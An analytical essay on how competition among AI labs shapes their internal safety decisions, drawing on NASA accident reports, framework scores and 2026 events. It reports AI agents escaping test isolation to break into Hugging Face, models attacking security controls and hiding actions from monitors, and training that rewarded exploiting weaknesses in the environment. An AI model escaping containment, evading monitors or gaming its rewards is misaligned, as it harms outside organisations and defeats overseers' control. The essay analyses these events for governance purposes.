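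Later work casts doubt on the idea that ignorance is safer. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that laboratories would slow down if they all published their capability findings at once, because none could get ahead. This doesn't contradict the 2013 result, since publishing a method gives rivals the capability, while teams in the 2013 model learn only who has it. But Gan also cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. In the 2013 model, each team chooses only once, so it can't respond to a rival's restraint.

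AI companies know a good deal about each other's released models but much less about unreleased ones. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) represents this by letting rivals observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay.

Gan also finds that each laboratory races harder when there are more of them, under his main assumption about how the total danger depends on the number of laboratories. In his worked example, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A limit on research that applied to all three would extend this to 69 months. If only one laboratory held back, the others would slow down only partly, so the risk would fall much less than under a shared limit. Gan took the 18 months from a published scenario and set the strength of competition to fit it, so these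 numbers illustrate the argument and are not forecasts.

Competition does not have to lead to a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the stronger side as more likely, but not certain, to win, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to prefer a moratorium on superintelligence.

AI companies' safety policies already include part of the race model's logic. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that, under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic also promised that in this case it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had provisions that also measured risk partly against what competitors were doing.

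The industry's Frontier Model Forum defends such flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. That is a fair concern, but if every company measures its risk against the others, one company's lower standard gives the rest a reason to lower theirs.

### Five routes inside a company

The race model's main limit is that it treats a company as a single decision-maker that knows and chooses its level of safety. At OpenAI or Meta, safety depends on many smaller decisions about test dates, chips and access, and nobody chooses an overall level such as 0.4. The people who make these decisions also want different things. A researcher who could join a competitor next month probably minds that competitor's success less than the chief executive does. Competition can reduce safety only by changing some of these decisions, which it could do in at least five ways.

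Testing time is probably the easiest thing to cut, because many tests come at the end of a schedule that already has a launch date. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies research on industrial disasters to AI and argues that projects under pressure often make up for delays by using up their safety margins. One of its examples is the submarine USS *Scorpion*, which sank after the US Navy had left safety-critical work out of its overhaul to get it back into service sooner. The cause of the sinking is still disputed, so the omitted work may not have caused it.

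If competition shortens safety tests at an AI company, the tests should get shorter when a competitor has just launched or when training finishes late, while the launch date stays the same. Without that effect, the company would be expected to delay the launch when tests run late or give worrying results. The reported cut in testing time at OpenAI fits the first pattern, but it also fits the company's explanation that automation made tests faster. Repeating the longer tests after release would help distinguish between these explanations. If they found dangers that the short tests had missed, automation would not fully explain the cut.

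A safety decision also depends on whether someone must prove that a launch is safe or that it is unsafe. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the 1986 breakup of the space shuttle *Challenger*, found that NASA had required a contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe. An AI company does something similar if it plans to launch a model unless its safety team finds a serious danger by a set date. Each day cut from testing then makes a launch more likely without making the model safer.

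Companies can also withhold money, staff or chips from safety work. In 1990 the US General Accounting Office found that safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after NASA lost a second shuttle and its crew, found that the problem had persisted. A manager who funds the people who check her work can weaken their oversight just by balancing her budget.

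*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time to study AI systems at each level of capability and encourages developers to put most human and AI labour into making systems more capable.

If safety's share of chips and staff fell after a competitor's release, and executives refused safety requests more often than other requests, that would be evidence that competition diverts resources from safety. If competition had no such effect, the share would stay steady even in bad quarters. Both the share and the amount matter, because a fast-growing company can give safety more chips each year while safety's share shrinks. OpenAI's refusals of its Superalignment team's requests are good evidence of a shortage, but weaker evidence that the company singled out safety, because researchers working outside its main language models later had similar complaints.

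Third, bad news gets weaker as it passes up through management. The Rogers Commission found that NASA's decision process had allowed "internal flight safety problems to bypass key Shuttle managers". It thought that the people who approved the launch would probably have stopped it if they had known all the facts. This can happen without anyone lying, for example when a tester writes ten pages, her manager summarises them in one, and an executive tells the board that there are some open issues.

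Sometimes managers also change the analysis. Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank found from its risk models that rising interest rates could cause losses on its bonds. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, it collapsed after such losses set off a run.

Someone with access could test whether a company filters bad news by comparing the testers' original report with what the chief executive and the board read. The company is filtering if warnings in the report are missing from what they read, or if directors learn of a danger from the press. In a company without this problem, unwelcome findings reach the board in writing before a launch and sometimes delay it. Helen Toner's complaint that Sam Altman had given OpenAI's board inaccurate information about safety processes concerns the last step, from the chief executive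 to the board.

Fourth, sceptics may leave. Kroll and colleagues note that leading AI experts can choose their employers and do move to companies that they think take safety seriously. This may be good for the new employer, but it leaves fewer sceptics at the old one. Suppose ten people review a launch and four object. If three of the objectors resign and aren't replaced, only one of the remaining seven people objects at the next review, and the group looks close to agreement although nobody has changed their mind.

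If competitive pressure is reducing dissent in safety reviews by driving objectors out, people who objected to a decision should leave at a higher rate than colleagues in similar jobs, and reviews should become more unanimous without better evidence of safety. Otherwise, objectors should stay about as long as those colleagues, or their successors should object just as often.

The fifth route is secrecy. A company that fears losing its methods to a competitor limits how many people can see them, and it may shut out its own safety staff. They would then learn about a new training method late, or test an old version of a model because they can't get the current one. One sign of this harm would be that safety staff see plans and training results later than the researchers do.

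Meta's TBD Lab works in closed offices, which is a reason to ask whether competitive pressure is affecting its safety decisions. Restricting access is harmless if the right safety staff still have it. Secrecy can also protect the public, because a dangerous model is a greater risk if someone steals it.

### What NASA's accidents add

NASA's accidents also show a slower process, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". An anomaly occurs, nothing terrible follows, and people gradually start treating it as normal. Before the *Challenger* accident, the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets repeatedly behaved in ways the design did not allow. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), managers came to see this as an acceptable risk.

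The same thing happened with the insulating foam that damaged *Columbia*. The board's chapter *History As Cause* (2003) notes that foam may have come off on every mission. By the time a piece fatally damaged *Columbia*'s wing, NASA had seen many foam strikes that did not destroy a shuttle. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan wrote most of that chapter, so the board's agreement with her theory is not independent confirmation.

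An AI company could drift in the same way. If a model got around a restriction in one of every 50 test runs and did no harm, staff might list it as known behaviour after a dozen such cases and continue. Competition would make this more tempting, since an investigation takes time that a competitor can use. To detect the drift, someone would have to compare what the company tolerates now with the rules it wrote before the first case.

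Vaughan also used the term "structural secrecy" for the way layers of administration keep information separated without anyone meaning to hide it. While *Columbia* was still in orbit, a team of engineers with the right expertise examined the foam strike, but they had little direct connection to the managers running the mission. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called this the most compelling reason for the poor communication. Giving safety staff access to a secretive AI lab would therefore not be enough if they never met the people who run it.

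After *Challenger*, NASA created a new safety office at its headquarters, but did not give it direct authority over the agency's safety work. By 2003, the safety staff were silent again and the schedule pressure had returned. The pressure came from budgets, which had lost 40% of their purchasing power over a decade, and from the timetable for building the space station, rather than from competition. NASA had no commercial competitor for the shuttle, and its race with the Soviet Union was over.

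This makes NASA an imperfect precedent for a race between companies. It also means that short tests or lost warnings at OpenAI or Meta are not proof of competitive pressure. The best clue would be timing, such as tests becoming shorter just after competitors released new models.

### What reliable organisations do

Some organisations run dangerous technology with few serious accidents. Researchers who study these high-reliability organisations think that good design and management can make up for ordinary human mistakes. Proponents of normal accident theory are more pessimistic and think that complex technology makes some accidents unavoidable. The Columbia board drew on both theories but thought that neither fully explained the loss of the shuttle.

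High-reliability organisations treat small irregularities as warnings and make clear who is responsible for a decision. They investigate failures mainly to improve the system, rather than to assign blame. Kroll and colleagues also stress that an organisation has to agree beforehand which concerns will stop the work, so that staff don't have to win the same argument each time.

Technology companies already do this to keep their services running. A company might decide that a service can be unavailable for 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has been down that long, engineers can stop launching new features until it is reliable again. Managers can usually overrule the engineers, but must then explain why.

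An unreliable service loses customers, so companies have a financial reason to be careful. But a small chance of a catastrophe may cost a company nothing for years. Kroll and colleagues therefore think outside pressure, such as regulation, has to constrain companies where safety conflicts with their interests. They write about AI systems already in use, and they reject speculation about the future, but their point about incentives also applies to superintelligence.

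In 2002, a task force proposed giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" to a NASA shuttle launch, so the shuttle could not fly without the office's consent. OpenAI's safety staff, by contrast, can only advise the company's leaders.

### Scores for risk culture

To measure what companies promise about safety, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. Scores ranged from 0% for a practice that a framework leaves out to 100% for an exemplary one. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed the results. Vague language such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm promise.

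The criteria came from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which adapted methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It recommends, for example, auditors who are free of peer pressure and can challenge decisions. These are high standards for a young industry, and the median score was only 18%. The governance score covers oversight, audits, transparency and culture.

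| Company | Whole framework | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |

Three of the governance criteria dealt with culture. Anthropic and xAI scored 50% on leaders' commitment to managing risk, while Meta and Google DeepMind scored 10%. The chip maker NVIDIA scored highest on considering risk in daily work, with 75%. Anthropic and xAI followed with 50%, and eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less.

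The scores for letting staff speak up varied most. Anthropic got 90% for promising anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and no contracts that would discourage former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Microsoft and xAI got 75%. OpenAI got 25% because it had a whistleblowing policy but did not promise to protect people who used it. This criterion is directly relevant to whether leaders hear bad news and whether sceptical staff stay.

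A score based on a company's documents may not reflect its culture. NASA told the Columbia board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. That statement would probably have scored well, but the board found that it "did not reflect reality". Among the AI companies, xAI scored 75% for speaking up but released its Grok 4 model without the safety documentation it had promised. Google DeepMind, by contrast, may have better habits than its brief description of its governance suggests.

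Stelling and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say they assessed whether a promise exists, not how good it is. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that scored 90% for speaking up. They assessed Anthropic's policy as it stood before the February 2026 revision, which dropped the company's promise to pause on its own.

Still, the scores are useful for holding companies to their promises. If Anthropic punished an employee for reporting a violation, the employee could cite a specific promise, while one at OpenAI would have had much less to cite. Culture is harder to observe. Kroll and colleagues warn that it can't be installed like software, and that appointing an official critic achieves little if colleagues treat the criticism as a formality. A better measure would be what happened the last few times someone objected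 to a launch.

### How conflict could protect safety

Conflict inside an AI company could also make it more careful. Researchers who can train frontier models are scarce, as Meta's pay offers showed, so they can demand safety measures as well as money. A chief executive might accept a two-week delay to keep ten researchers whom a competitor would hire immediately. Threatening to leave is more useful than leaving, because a researcher who resigns can no longer object from inside the company.

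In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how strong a threat to quit can be, but they used it to bring back a chief executive whom the board did not trust. Such a threat therefore protects safety only if the staff want safety, and some of the researchers Meta tried to hire cared most about building AI as fast as possible. The scarcity of researchers also mainly protects those whose skills the company needs for its next model, and it did not save the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026.

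Rival groups within a company may also check each other. A product group that will be held responsible for a model's flaws has a reason to look for them, and researchers who want another month of training have a reason to point out what the model can't yet do safely. High-reliability organisations give people overlapping duties so that one group can catch another's mistakes.

Rival groups inside a company can agree on something that safety staff would question. In the accounts of Alexandr Wang's dispute with Chris Cox at Meta, neither man argued for more safety tests. A dispute that delays a model gives testers more time only if they already have something to test.

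The third reason for hope comes from the race model, in which a leader with a bigger margin can be more cautious. With e = 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the safety level from 0.4 to 0.8. By this argument, a careful company should try to get well ahead and then use its lead to improve safety. Anthropic's founders made a similar case for building frontier models. The argument is strongest if the leader can tell how far ahead it is.

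Every company can use this argument to justify speeding up, but only one can lead. If two careful companies both speed up to gain a lead, they may end up as close together as before. On the Artificial Analysis index, a crude measure, the best models of October 2026 scored too close together to suggest that any company had a large lead to give up.

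## 2026: releases, pauses and resignations as tests of safety decisions

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all held back a model or stopped some training on safety grounds, so companies do not always give in to competitive pressure. But a company can also pause because of public scrutiny. A pause is better evidence of caution if it was expensive and came before the model had harmed anyone, so it matters who decided to pause and what had just happened.

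### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had promised to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to keep them safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy containing this promise. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relied more on safety roadmaps and risk reports.

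The change follows from Anthropic's founding argument that a careful company loses its influence if it stops while others continue. It also fits the race model, in which a bigger lead leaves more room for caution.

Transformer covered the new policy under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*. The criticism has merit, because the policy lets Anthropic keep going when the race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead and has an interest in finding it small.

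Anthropic's leaders made this change months before the accidents of the summer. They gave up nothing at the time, and the change could spare them a long delay later. Of all the decisions of 2026, this one is the clearest support for the claim about pressure, because a company known for caution weakened a safety rule with its competitors in mind. Still, Anthropic paused that summer without having promised to.

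The same month, OpenAI broke up its Mission Alignment team, a small group that explained the company's mission to employees and the public, Platformer reported. OpenAI had already closed its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. The Mission Alignment team did not test models or approve releases, so its closure is weak evidence about safety decisions.

### OpenAI slows down after the Hugging Face break-in

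In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

OpenAI had received warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In late May an internal team noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A monitoring tool raised a second alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

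Employees on duty, rather than Sam Altman or the board, let the test continue in June. They may have worried about delaying research, or they may have grown used to agents behaving strangely, as NASA's managers grew used to foam strikes. Either way it was a poor decision in hindsight, but only the first explanation would involve pressure.

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then checked each kind of work before allowing it again. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes both steps. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

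These pauses followed a public accident, so they don't show what OpenAI would have done without one. The decision about Astra, its next flagship, is more informative because Astra had played no part in the break-in. On 7 August OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework, and that it would slow the model's development, as the framework required. A test result and a rule written years earlier had delayed a valuable product, though OpenAI could hardly have ignored the rule three weeks after the news from Hugging Face. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

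OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the only part of this it quantified was the computing overhead of its new monitoring. The pause was also partial, since smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as Fortune pointed out in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Two of the changes would help with weaknesses that had worried OpenAI's safety staff in earlier years. The company moved safety and alignment research into its new secure systems before other waiting work. Under Superalignment, safety researchers had struggled to get chips.

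OpenAI also shifted the burden of proof after a serious alert to those who want to continue. Safety, security and research staff now have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to stop the activity. In June, the test had continued because nobody on call thought there was enough reason to stop it.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and said it would release the model soon with stronger protections. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why. In one test, the company gave models extremely difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual protections, tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks,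 compared with 59% for the older model. OpenAI's other filters would have to catch the remaining requests, about one in 12. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber skills.

Astra's release began within days, less than four weeks after the warning of 7 August. OpenAI had delayed the model, strengthened it and tested it again, as it should in a working safety process. But OpenAI designed the tests and judged the results itself. To outsiders, a company that set the launch date first and added whatever protections it could finish in time might look much the same.

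### Whether haste or short staffing was to blame

Between late July and mid-August, OpenAI let two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spend six days at the company studying the break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in roughly 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

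The investigators reached no conclusion in their report about whether haste at OpenAI was to blame, because they were investigating the agents' behaviour. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. An investigation into whether the company had rushed would have started with those earlier incidents.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which METR valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues admit that they considered how the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgements in drafting and editing it, but they stand by their conclusions. Their admission is a reason to want investigators who don't depend on a company's invitation.

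OpenAI gives mainly technical causes for the Hugging Face incident. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment. The lessons in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* include that models are becoming more capable and that security controls need to work independently of one another.

Technical failures can start with management decisions. Before July, OpenAI did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. It concentrated on those it considered riskiest, and a company short of chips has a reason to classify few runs that way. OpenAI also believes that the protections on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but it had reduced the safeguards on the models in the test. Reducing safeguards is normal when testing what a model can do, since a model that refuses every dangerous request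 reveals little about its skills, but it makes isolating the test much more important.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He called the break-in the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta counted 80 known incidents. He wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from practices he considers risky, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

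OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Other companies' models had also broken into real systems during tests, which makes it less likely that the cause was unique to OpenAI. This doesn't rule out haste, since all of these companies were racing.

Bonta's statement is an accusation by one side in a lawsuit. The case may still produce better evidence than the reviews did, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over documents and its employees to testify. Elon Musk's lawsuit revealed much of what outsiders know about the November 2023 dispute. To test the claim about haste, the court would need to know how many people were on call on 27 June, what deadline they faced, and whether anyone had asked them to keep the test running.

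METR has since called for fuller investigations into root causes. Investigators would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the bad behaviour and whether the company's fixes would prevent it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledged that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

### Anthropic's pauses

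On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In mid-August it still maintained that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called the contrast with OpenAI "a bit of a script flip". Both companies were preparing to go public, so a long delay could have been expensive for either.

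On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. This fits its statement two weeks earlier, since a company can stop certain training without stopping work on a model. Like OpenAI's first pause, Anthropic's came after real break-ins.

In November, Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed a stage of pre-training to strengthen safety, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns patterns from huge amounts of data, and a delay there can push back everything that follows. The delay suggests that Anthropic was still willing to give up time for safety after dropping its promise. How far it set the company back depends on how long it lasted and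 whether Anthropic could use the chips for other work in the meantime.

### OpenAI pauses again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September OpenAI paused training again, this time for its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company said it had contained the incident. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

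OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after fixing the flaws and blocking internet access, but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

The day before, METR and Redwood Research had published results from a pilot review carried out earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes. The review took place too early to show whether monitoring worked properly on 1 October, but it is a good reason not to accept OpenAI's assurance without an outside test.

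OpenAI's decision about its next model is harder to explain by pressure. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that in late September, just before its developer conference, OpenAI dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done worse in safety tests. OpenAI described the decision as a postponement to give it more time to meet its safety criteria.

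OpenAI's leaders, who have the final say on releases, gave up a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, although no outsider had reported harm from the model. Meta launched Muse Wonder that same month. If competition always overrode a bad test result, OpenAI would have released Astra anyway, perhaps with a few extra restrictions.

The circumstances were unusual, though, because caution also served OpenAI's own interests. The company had paused its training a week earlier because a different model had reached the internet, and another accident with a newly released model would have been a disaster for it. On 17 November, about seven weeks after the decision, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Whether the delay improved safety depends largely on whether the new model passed the tests that GPT-6.1 had done badly on, judged by the same standard.

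### Meta's safety staff and its delayed model

None of the four groups that Alexandr Wang set up at Meta in August 2025 was devoted mainly to safety. By June 2026 he had created such a group, known internally as TBA, or "To Be Aligned", according to the Financial Times. The name is a play on TBD Lab.

A dedicated team is better than none, but how much better depends on whether TBA can get chips from the researchers it checks, see a model early and delay its release. Delaying a release may be difficult if the team reports to the same man who wants the model finished.

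Meta also hired people from Virtue AI, a security start-up that had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and a US government standards agency. They joined in June, and by 2 October Meta was letting them go. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta attributed this to clashing work styles. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned" and that Meta Superintelligence Labs remained focused on safety, alignment and the risks of frontier models.

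Stone's explanation may be accurate. Hiring a whole group from a start-up often goes badly, and Meta also lost many people who did not work on safety. But Meta lost safety expertise ten days before it released Muse Wonder, its strongest model so far. There is no evidence that the Virtue staff objected to anything about a release, though "work styles" would be a convenient description if they had. The episode mostly shows how unsettled Meta's safety staffing was.

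Mark Zuckerberg offered better evidence of caution in mid-September, when he said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. The delay would have set back a company trying to catch up. But he mentioned it while arguing that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and it supported his argument. Meta had also admitted in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in that its own models had hacked real systems during testing, so it too had reason to fear another incident when it delayed the model.

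### Employees ask for a slower pace

Later in July, after the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", with more than 1,100 signatures at launch. They wanted to slow the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI later fired wrote in a letter that one of them, Jasmine Wang, had coined the word "pacing" for this, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

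The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 had 13 signatories, six of whom signed anonymously. An AI company can ignore or replace a few critics, but it would struggle to train its next model if hundreds of employees refused to work on it. The employees had at least shown their managers how many of them were worried.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. This required fairly little of them, because a company can support slowing down together and keep going until the others agree. OpenAI also paused some training that summer, but it had the break-in to deal with, so it's impossible to say how much the letter contributed.

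Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in protest in early September and warned that AI could kill all humans. According to KJZZ, the Hugging Face break-in contributed to his decision, and his warnings drew lawmakers' attention. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, and so gave up money.

That sacrifice is good reason to think Coxon meant what he said, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he made a specific complaint about resources and priorities that other people could check, whereas Coxon was concerned about where the technology as a whole was heading. Coxon left Anthropic even though its safety framework had scored highest among the 12 companies that SaferAI assessed, so strong written promises had not been enough to reassure him.

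The treatment of the three OpenAI researchers suggests that staff influence had limits. Two of them had investigated the break-in. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation, said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. Mikita Balesni said he was told he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denied sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property.

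Wang said she was dismissed over her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get the IT staff to remove it. OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in their letter.

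Outsiders can't tell who is right without the evidence OpenAI relied on. Companies need to protect secrets, especially about models that could help attackers. But even if OpenAI followed its rules, firing the people who worked most closely with outside investigators gives their former colleagues a reason to be careful about what they tell future investigators.

### Amodei asks for a slowdown and Zuckerberg disagrees

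On 12 September, shortly after Coxon left, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate internationally. The only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others was to bring in outside evaluators. Altman agreed with the aim and promised the same kind of evaluators at OpenAI.

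Amodei's position is consistent with the policy Anthropic adopted in February. He would slow down if the others did, because that would avoid handing the lead to a less careful company. A shared slowdown would also suit Anthropic commercially, because its models were among the best and competitors would find it harder to catch up.

Three days later, Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, citing the delayed Muse model as an example of a company acting on its own. If each company can be trusted to delay a dangerous model, there is less need for a common rule, which could do harm by stopping safe models too. But Meta was still behind its competitors and had the most to lose from a freeze.

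The race model supports Amodei on the main point, because a company that slows down alone may be overtaken. Zuckerberg's approach depends on every company being careful, including the one under the most pressure. The weakness of Amodei's approach is that nobody had agreed on how to measure the pace or check that competitors were keeping to it.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a common limit to capability and on what they would have to demonstrate before going past it. One requirement could be a new way to monitor models that doesn't depend on reading their reasoning steps. The proposal did not bind any company, including OpenAI.

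### Real power for safety staff, or action after harm

Some people will see the pauses as a sign that safety staff had gained real power, while others will think the companies acted only after accidents had embarrassed them. The order of events partly supports both views.

| Decision | What came before it | Harm outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, summer | Hugging Face break-in | Yes |
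| OpenAI slows Astra, 7 August | Its own cybersecurity tests | None reported from Astra |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training, summer | Its models' break-ins at three organisations | Yes |
| Meta delays a Muse model, by mid-September | Safety and security concerns | Meta's models had hacked real systems, but the link is unclear |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, 20 September | A research model reached the internet | OpenAI says it contained the incident |
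| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | Worse results in its own safety tests | None reported from this model |
| Anthropic delays a stage of pre-training, by November | A decision to strengthen safety | None reported |

The events of May and June are strong evidence that OpenAI's safety staff had too little power. The company had two warnings but stopped only after its agents had broken into another business. If a member of the safety team could have halted the test on 27 June without justifying it to anyone, the July break-in might not have happened.

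After July, OpenAI twice held back a model because of its own tests, and Anthropic delayed part of its training. Embarrassment can't easily explain all of these decisions, since no outsider would have known about GPT-6.1 Astra's test results if OpenAI had released the model without disclosing them.

The most likely explanation combines the two. Safety staff had made many of the same arguments for years, and the accidents made it much riskier for executives to reject them. Launching despite a bad test result could now lead to a lawsuit, a government inquiry or the loss of hundreds of employees. On this view, staff did have power in the autumn of 2026, but much of it depended on public alarm.

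If safety staff have had influence mainly because the companies feared another scandal, they could lose it as attention fades, and the companies would then delay fewer models even when test results are just as bad. If safety staff have gained lasting authority, the companies should still be stopping tests and postponing launches after a quiet year. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule is promising because it doesn't depend on anyone's mood, but the company could rewrite it, as Anthropic rewrote its promise.

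### What embedded evaluators would add

Most outside tests of AI models take place shortly before a release, when evaluators have a few days or weeks to test a nearly finished system. An evaluator working inside the company could follow decisions as people make them. She could read the alert of 27 June, ask the staff on call why they let the test continue, and compare their answer with the company's rules. She might also notice if tests got shorter after a competitor's launch, or if warnings didn't reach the board.

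On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the company linked the agreements to the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it had signed in September.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce is checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire is studying what happens inside models as they train, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

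This is useful technical work by capable people, but Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He concludes that the agreements fall well short of the access Altman promised in September, and the three fired researchers agree. Balesni recalled that during his last week, after Altman's public promise, outside auditors were still negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access.

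The terms of Apollo's agreement show how hard it is to combine access with independence. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, and readers would then know that something was missing. But an employee's account of pressure from a manager could still go unpublished, because Apollo might be unable to confirm it independently.

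Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and Transluce can't tell the public what it learns about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations intend to do about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would learn how test results affect OpenAI's decisions to release models. That later work would come closer than anything else in the four agreements to testing whether pressure overrides safety.

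Under these agreements, even an evaluator with complete access could not stop a launch. Her influence would come from publishing what she saw. That gives a company a reason to behave well, and also to choose evaluators it expects to get along with.

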